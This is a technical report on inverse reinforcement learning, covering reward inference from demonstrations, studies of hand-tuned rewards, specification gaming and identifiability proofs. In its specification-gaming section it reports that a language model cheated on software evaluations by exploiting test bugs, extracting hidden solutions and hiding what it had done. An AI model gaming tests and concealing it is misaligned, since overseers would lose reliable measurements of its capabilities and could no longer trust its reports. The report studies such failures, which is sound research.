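# Inverse reinforcement learning with rewards that are hard to specify, goals that change and demonstrations that are noisy

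## Learning a reward from behaviour: the problem and the reasons for it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a program) is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The inferred goal is expressed as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. The agent should maximise the sum of these numbers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell (1998) introduced the inverse problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring what people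 want from what they choose.

The practical appeal of IRL is that people could demonstrate a task instead of specifying its reward numerically. Most drivers, for example, can show a learner how to drive, but hardly any could write down the numbers that separate good driving from bad.

### Driving as a decision problem

A car on a busy motorway is always in some *state*: its lane and speed, and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. The driver chooses an *action*, such as braking, accelerating or moving one lane over. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Braking almost always slows the car, but an attempt to change lanes may fail if no other driver leaves a gap. States, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

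The reward has to weigh conflicting aims against each other. Suppose it gives +1 for each step at full speed, −3 for each step spent too close to the car in front and −0.5 for each lane change. A driver stuck behind a lorry can stay back and lose speed, close up and take the penalty for the short gap, or pull out and take the penalty for the lane change. The right choice depends on the numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add distance from the kerb, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. They admit that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness") but hard to turn into a function of lanes, gaps and speeds. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks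 right.

Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which one multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies three steps ahead is worth 0.9³ now, or about 0.73. The *return* is the discounted sum over the whole drive:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Because chance is involved, one policy can produce many different drives. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, therefore define the aim of reinforcement learning as the highest *expected* return. A policy's expected return, also called its value, is the average return over all the drives it might produce. This report also uses Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from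 then on.

### The problem in 2000 and a first use of it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from an agent's optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They wanted to help machines acquire skills from experts and to help scientists find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Two of their three algorithms require the complete policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is usually all an observer has. In every case, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell addressed this with a heuristic, choosing among the rewards that fit one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

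Abbeel and Ng turned this into a method for learning tasks. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, measurable properties of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here each φ is a feature, such as "in the right-hand lane" or "collision", and each w is its weight. The engineer supplies the features and the algorithm looks for the weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it accumulates. A long recording of the motorway driver can therefore be reduced to a few totals, such as those for speed, close following and lane changes. A second policy with the same totals has the same value under any weights. If its totals are within a distance ε of the driver's, its value is within ε of the driver's, provided that the weight vector has length at most 1.

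The algorithm therefore hunts for matching totals.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, the engineer either inspects the collected policies and picks one, or has the agent choose among several at random, in proportions that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds before the loop ends and the number of demonstrations that suffice both grow only slightly faster than the number of features. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

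Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a simulated car that moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic around it. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad (in one, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible). The algorithm reproduced every style. In the courteous one, the human spent about 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%, with almost no collisions in either case. The learned reward weights were mostly sensible too, negative for collisions and highest for the right lane. But the courteous driver also preferred the middle lane to the left, and the weights for those two lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077, so the learned reward barely reflected that preference even though the policy drove correctly. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward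 function correctly" and that their guarantee covers only how well the agent performs.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

If the agent only has to drive like the demonstrator, inferring a reward needs justification, because the agent can learn to imitate directly. *Behaviour cloning* does this by using supervised learning to train a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from each recorded state, without inferring a reward.

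One weakness of cloning is that errors compound. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* attribute this to training the copy on states the expert reached, then using it in states it reaches itself. A small error takes the car somewhere the expert never was, and with no example to follow there, the copy makes further errors. A known remedy, DAGGER, is to keep asking the expert what to do in the states the copy visits, which takes more of the expert's time.

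A reward is also compact. In a second experiment from 2004, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with one reward weight for each of 64 blocks and moves that failed 30% of the time. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. The comparison favoured their algorithm, because the true reward had exactly the form it assumed and the copying program could not generalise from one square to another, whereas a neural network might have. Still, the experiment shows that learning a reward can take fewer demonstrations because 64 numbers are easier to estimate than an action for each of 16,384 squares.

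A learned reward may also carry over to new conditions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward intact. For example, a policy copied from driving on dry roads would brake too late on a wet one, but an agent that has the reward and knows how the car now handles can replan and brake earlier.

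Learning the reward may even allow the agent to outperform its teacher. A tired driver who drifts in the lane is presumably trying to stay in the middle of it. An agent that closely copies the driver will drift too, but one that has inferred the driver's aim can keep to the middle more steadily.

How closely an inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real preferences depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a mismatch is acceptable as long as the resulting behaviour is good, from learning what someone wants, where the reward itself has to be right. Suppose a driver on a dry road always keeps 30 metres behind the car in front. A reward for keeping 30 metres fits this behaviour, and so does a reward for keeping enough room to stop. Either will do for imitation on dry roads. But stopping takes a longer distance in the rain, so an agent with the first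 reward will follow too closely there, even though it matches everything the driver did. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the dry road. Transfer to new conditions is one of the best reasons for inferring a reward, but a reward that is good enough for imitation may not be good enough for transfer.

### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from actions, an IRL method needs a *demonstrator model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) names three such models as the most common in the literature.

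Ng and Russell assumed an *optimal* demonstrator, who always takes an action with the highest Q(s,a). Taken literally, this assumption rules out mistakes. An inferior action has probability zero, so a single observed action eliminates every reward that would make it inferior.

The *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with errors rarer the more they cost:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a))

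P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each action by its sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. The exponential function, exp, makes every result positive and turns differences in Q into ratios of probability. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If overtaking the lorry has Q = 2 and staying behind it has Q = 1, the driver overtakes 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and more than 99% with β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the optimal demonstrator.

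The *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator has a similar mathematical form but a different justification. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. When many patterns of behaviour match the demonstrated feature totals, the principle of maximum entropy is to assume the least predictable one, because any other would add a preference without evidence. "Causal" restricts the calculation to what the agent could know at the time. For example, a driver who pulls out does not yet know whether the car behind will speed up. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the entropy of a whole drive comes partly from the dynamics and partly from the driver's choices, and that only the driver's part should be maximised.

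Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the resulting policy. Action probabilities are again proportional to an exponential, exp(Q_soft(s,a)), but the recursion for Q_soft replaces the ordinary calculation's value of the best next action with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_soft) over all next actions. This "softened" maximum is larger when there are several good ways to continue.

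*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch, and route 3 is separate from the start. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good options at the first junction and takes each half the time, so route 3 gets 50% and the others 25% each. Under maximum entropy, every route gets a third. The softened value of the shared stretch is higher by log 2 because two good routes lie beyond it, and this makes the stretch twice as likely to be chosen as route 3. (The 2008 and 2010 models coincide in a road network where each turn reliably leads to the intended road.) An observer who sees a driver take route 3 half the time would therefore conclude under the Boltzmann-rational model that the routes are equally attractive, but under maximum entropy that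 route 3 is better.

### From actions to an estimate

Given a model of the demonstrator, estimating the reward is a statistical problem. The *likelihood* of a candidate reward is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have produced the recorded actions. The estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 comes up behind a slow lorry ten times in identical conditions, overtakes eight times and stays put twice. Let d be the difference in Q between overtaking and staying. The probability of overtaking is then p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the likelihood of the record is p⁸(1 − p)². If d = 0, the likelihood is about 0.0010. If d = 3, it is about 0.0015, because a driver with so strong a preference would be unlikely to stay put twice. The likelihood is highest, at about 0.0067, when p = 0.8, which corresponds to d = log 4, or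 roughly 1.39. If overtaking brings two extra units of speed and a lane-change penalty of 0.5, this value of d implies a weight on speed of about 0.94. However, the probability depends only on the product of β and d, so an observer who assumed β = 2 would infer half the difference from the same ten encounters.

Real problems have many weights and long sequences of actions, so the computer climbs towards the peak in steps. Ziebart and his co-authors showed in 2010 that, in the causal entropy model, the direction of each step is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals that the model predicts under the current weights. If the driver changed lanes more often than predicted, the weight on lane changes goes up. The climb ends when the two sets of totals agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition, but the result here is a single policy.

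The same paper tests the claim that an agent can outdo its teacher. Ziebart and colleagues generated five short flights of a simulated helicopter by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. A method that looked for a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) under which these flights were optimal did badly, since no such function existed. The causal entropy model allowed for random deviations from optimal control. The best controller for the cost it inferred had a lower cost than the demonstrations under the original cost function. Ziebart and his co-authors argue that the learned controller can never do worse than the demonstrator, provided that the true cost grows with the square of the deviation, as it did here.

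### What stands in the way

The lorry example was easy because it assumed a lot, including the form of the reward and the formula for the driver's errors. With IRL, the engineer does not have to set the weights, but someone still has to choose the features and the demonstrator model. If the features leave out passengers' comfort, no choice of weights can add it, although Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss in performance stays in proportion to what is missing. The demonstrator model is harder to get right. Skalse and Abate regard the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour as far more complex than any of the three standard models, so that in practice there is always some *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed relation and the real one.

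Another difficulty is that goals change. The calculation used one set of weights for all ten encounters. Perhaps the driver was late for the first five and overtook every time, then stopped worrying about the time and overtook in three of the remaining five. The pooled estimate would then give an intermediate level of haste that the driver never had.

The remaining difficulty is error in the demonstrations. The phrase "ideal demonstrations are noisy" can mean that even behaviour offered as expert contains mistakes. A method that treats every action as deliberate will infer a purpose behind each one. The phrase can also mean that some noise makes demonstrations more informative, as it did in the ten encounters. If the driver had overtaken all ten times, the likelihood would have kept rising as d grew, and the record would have shown that overtaking was better but not how much better. The two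 lapses made it possible to estimate the size of the preference, but only because the observer knew the rule by which lapses occur, including the value of β.

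## Studies of engineers who write and tune rewards by hand

The usual argument for IRL starts from the claim that people are bad at writing rewards. Abbeel and Ng supported this claim only with their own experience of driving. Researchers have since gathered better evidence, some by checking the rewards in published papers and others by watching practitioners write new ones.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

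In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a drive. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the authors. Eight teams also explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained an agent on it, watched how it drove and changed the weights or features until the driving looked right.

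The review proposes eight checks for a reward function. One is whether the function gives a higher return to a car that stays parked than to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Any sensible reward function should, because everyone would rank the parked car higher.

Among the ten papers was the one that introduced the driving simulator CARLA. Its reward for each step was

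r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Δd is progress towards the goal in metres, and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the oncoming lane. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h is halfway along a 1 km route when it swerves fully out of its lane and hits something hard enough to destroy it. Its return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A parked car's return is 0, so by this measure crashing halfway is much better than not setting off. To reverse the order, the weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its published value.

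Nine of the ten papers gave Knox and colleagues enough to make this comparison, and in seven of them the crash earned more than staying parked. (One of the seven concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

A stricter check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. One of the two papers that had passed dealt with a car crossing a junction. Knox and colleagues estimate its returns at −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a safe crossing. Crossing and waiting are equally good when the probability p of a safe crossing satisfies

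0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.83. An agent with this reward should therefore cross whenever the risk of a collision is below about one in six. The strictest of the nine rewards tolerated roughly one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues put at 2,000 times the rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no plausible change to the assumptions would close a gap of that size.

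Engineers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If it is too high, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that the reward should specify the goal, which does not change as the agent improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives competently, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value during training.

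Many of the published rewards contained terms for how the car should drive as well as for what it should achieve. Adding such terms is called *reward shaping*. An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of the drive, so engineers also reward behaviour that they expect to help. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, with terms for keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers in the close study used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

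Ng, Harada and Russell published a safe form of reward shaping, called *potential shaping*, in 1999. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the addition at step t is γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ), so the first part of each addition cancels the second part of the next. If the task continues indefinitely, or ends where the potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Potential shaping also bears on how much behaviour can reveal about a reward.

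The remaining checks cover loopholes that trained agents exploit, missing features such as passengers' comfort, and features that count the same harm twice, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill. Knox and colleagues also treat trial-and-error tuning and incomplete descriptions as warning signs in themselves. They suggest running the same checks on learned rewards.

Knox and colleagues ran into trouble themselves when they tried to write a reward term for progress. The obvious candidate, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. They would much rather use the service that cancels.

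### Practitioners at work on a small task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether trial and error leads to good rewards. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

Booth and colleagues used a test task called Hungry Thirsty, set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without hunger. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the true score is the number of steps without hunger, Booth and colleagues could check any reward against it.

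In the computational part, they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

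Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each ranking was based on ten training runs per reward, but the extreme cases held up. One reward led to an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with the A2C algorithm. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

Booth and colleagues call such a reward *overfitted*. An engineer who adjusts a reward until the agent performs well is partly compensating for the weaknesses of a particular algorithm and its settings, and other algorithms have different weaknesses. For example, Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards may keep an algorithm with a high learning rate from converging in the time allowed. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned on one algorithm puts the others at a disadvantage.

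The researchers then watched 30 people work on the same task for an hour each while thinking aloud. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning or used it in research, and most were doctoral students. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents would receive a bonus. Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Of the rewards submitted, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners.

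The main cause was that people judged states one at a time. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), worst to be both (−1.0), and better to be hungry but not thirsty (0.3) than thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). This ranking is reasonable for single states, but Booth and colleagues confirmed that the optimal policy for this reward is to drink endlessly. If the food is nine steps from the water, a trip without mishap earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps to the food, 1 on each of roughly ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 on each of the nine steps back, for a total of about 3.7 in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn up to 0.3 a step, or 8.4 in the same time, without ever eating. Of the 30 participants, 83% rated states in this way, and only 30% remarked at any point that rewards accumulate.

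Nearly all of them (97%) also used shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the true score alone.

Overfitting is harder to measure in the human data. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, Booth and colleagues count 15 (68%) as having overfitted, because an earlier reward of theirs did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was a gain of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per 200-step episode. With several rewards and three algorithms per person, some may have crossed it by chance. The 53% figure for wrong rewards is more reliable, since Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policies without relying on a noisy learning algorithm.

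### Scoring a reward against someone's preferences

Testing a reward by training an agent is slow and encourages overfitting. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that needs no training, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and the program ranks the same examples by their return under the proposed reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings:

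σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number that they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The four options (safe drive, risky drive, staying parked and crash) form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches most people's on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the options in each pair start from the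 same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. In each round, a participant saw two rewards and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trains better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. Their workload rating on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 with the rewards alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart added. They also finished faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded the time an expert would need to rank the episodes. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, and a participant could do well just by choosing the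 reward with the higher coefficient, so the results are less impressive than they look.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later set a more realistic problem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight features in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair under their current weights, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts in the group without the coefficient and 63% in the group with it (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

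Participants who had the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remains laborious even with a good score as a guide, and they then developed a method that learns the reward directly from the preferences.

### Specification gaming

A wrong reward does the most damage when the agent is good at maximising it. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the written objective without doing what its author wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In a well-known one from 2016, an agent controlling a boat in the computer game Coast Runners was supposed to finish the race as quickly as possible. Its designers had added a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly,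 and it never finished. Potential shaping would have prevented this, because a boat gains no potential by returning to the same state.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether flawed rewards do more harm when agents are more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents of increasing size on them and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly because agents beyond a certain size adopted a different kind of behaviour.

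One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the flawed reward was high average speed. The smaller agents merged into the traffic, while the larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and left it there. An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can increase the reward. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second and slow to 28 when a car joins them at 25. The average speed after the merge is (20 × 28 + 25)/21, or about 27.9. If the joining car stays on the slip road, it never completes its journey, but the average speed is higher, at (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6.

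Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of their cases, so a high correlation does not guarantee safety. An engineer who tested only the smaller agents would also have had little warning. But four of the nine flawed rewards did no such harm. In one version of the Atari game, larger agents mostly did better on both rewards.

Those agents each learned a single simulated task. By 2026 the same kind of behaviour was interfering with tests of general-purpose models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a suite of software tasks to estimate their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On 26 June METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's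 *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

The estimate therefore varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored these attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards neither figure as reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared. A test score is not a training reward, so the result does not show what OpenAI rewarded when it trained the model. But as with the boat, the written rule gave credit for something its authors did not want.

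### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers usually test a reward in a few environments and then let the agent maximise it everywhere. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent instead treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and takes into account where the designer tested it.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, set out the calculation. Let w be the true weights, w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down and M the environment in which the designer tested them. Let ξ be the best trajectory in M according to w̃. Then

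P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; w))

where R(ξ; w) is the return of that trajectory under the true weights. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, except that the demonstrator is now the designer and the "action" is the choice of a reward. Designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the test environment. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior probability of each candidate w gives a distribution over what the designer may have meant. The computation is heavy, because it requires the best trajectory for every reward that the designer might have written. Ratner and colleagues approximate it with a random sample of such rewards.

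Suppose a designer tests a car's reward only on dry roads and doesn't think about rain. Under one candidate for the true reward, driving fast on a wet road is harmless, and under another it is very bad. Every dry-road trajectory has the same return under both candidates, so the written reward is equally likely under both and the agent's prior stays the same. If that prior is 90% for "harmless" and 10% for "bad", driving fast in the rain is worth 1 if harmless and −3 if bad, and driving slowly is worth 0.5 either way, then the expected value of driving fast is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore still drive fast. To slow down, it needs a risk-averse planning rule, which gives extra weight to the worst case, as well as inference about the true reward.

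Ratner and colleagues used the same inference to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each test environment instead of looking for one that works in all of them. The program then combines these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. In two studies, with 30 and 60 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, participants adjusted sliders until a simulated agent followed a path shown on the screen. One study used a grid world and the other a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Averaged over the two, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than designing for all at once. It also reduced regret (the shortfall from the best achievable true reward) by 69.8% in new environments. In the grid world, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

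In follow-up experiments in the grid world, the method had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, but almost none when each contained only two or all five. It saved time with five environments, but the saving was not significant with three, seven or nine. The participants were not engineers, and they were copying a path they had been given, so they never had to decide what good behaviour would be.

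Many participants in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, which is the situation that inverse reward design assumes. But its formula also assumes that designers choose a reward by the behaviour it leads to, with some random error. Most of the participants thought about single states instead, which is a systematic error, so an agent that treated their rewards as noisy but sensible choices could misinterpret them.

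### Self-reports and small samples

Much of this evidence is self-reported, which is good enough for learning how engineers arrive at their rewards. The eight driving teams had nothing obvious to gain by admitting to trial and error, and Booth and colleagues also observed it directly when 28 of their 30 participants tried more than one reward. Self-reports are weaker evidence about tools. The people who used the alignment coefficient knew they had it, and watching a score rise may make the work feel easier whether or not the reward is improving.

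Sample size matters most when a study compares groups. In the Lunar Lander study, the five participants without the coefficient had a mean success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Since no success rate can exceed 1, these figures mean that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more good reward in that group would have doubled its mean and very likely removed the significant difference. A study this small can suggest that a tool helps but is too small to measure by how much.

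A sample of thirty is large enough to show that a mistake is common when half the participants make it, at least among graduate students with an hour to spend on an unfamiliar task. Professional engineers have more time and can ask colleagues, but their rewards also have many more than four numbers, and the published driving rewards suggest that experience does not solve the problem. These user studies all compare one way of writing rewards with another, and none had a group that demonstrated the task instead. They therefore show that writing rewards is hard, but they did not test whether inferring a reward from behaviour works any better.

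## Proofs about flawless demonstrators, and why some noise helps

Whether behaviour determines a reward is a mathematical question. The simplest version assumes that the model of the demonstrator is exactly right and that data is unlimited, so the observer knows the probability of every action in every state. IRL never has either in practice. Any uncertainty about the reward that remains under these assumptions is a problem of *identifiability*, which is how far unlimited data would determine the reward. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a better algorithm would remove it.

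### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a flawless demonstrator and asks which rewards make the demonstrated policy optimal. Let π(s) be the action that the demonstrator takes in state s, and V(s) the expected return from s under this policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

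The sums run over the possible next states s′. The condition means that no other action leads to better states on average than the one the demonstrator takes. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive it by comparing expected returns. The expected return from an action is R(s) plus γ times the sum for that action, and R(s) cancels because it is the same for every action.

A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, because V is then zero everywhere and both sides are 0. Martin points out in lecture slides on the same method that any reward that meets the constraints is a valid answer.

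A two-state example shows how many other rewards fit. Suppose a driver is either stuck behind a lorry, with reward x per step, or on the open road, with reward y, and can choose either state for the next step. The driver always chooses the open road. Then V(open) = y/(1 − γ) and V(stuck) = x + γy/(1 − γ), so V(open) − V(stuck) = y − x, and the condition reduces to y ≥ x. Even an observer who knows the driver's full policy can rule out only half of the possible pairs (x, y).

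Ng and Russell's widest-margin heuristic maximises y − x, which has no solution unless the rewards are capped. If they must lie between −1 and 1, the result is y = 1 and x = −1, whether the driver hates lorries or barely minds them. The heuristic rules out the zero reward, but the cap determines the size of the preference.

### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. (Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions.)

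*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so every return grows or shrinks by the same factor.

*Potential shaping*, introduced above as a safe way for engineers to add hints, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In IRL the same fact is a source of ambiguity. Take a chain of states A → B → C with γ = 0.9, where entering C earns 1, the step from A to B earns nothing and the task ends at C. Now put a potential of 10 on B and 0 on A and C. The step rewards become

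A → B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

B → C: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9

The return from A was 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is still 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the new reward. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, even though the new numbers make it look as if the agent likes B and dislikes C. For example, suppose that the agent can also wait at B. Under the original reward, waiting forever earns 0 and moving on earns 1. Under the new one, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which adds up to −10 if the agent waits forever, while moving on earns −9. Moving on is better by 1 in both cases.

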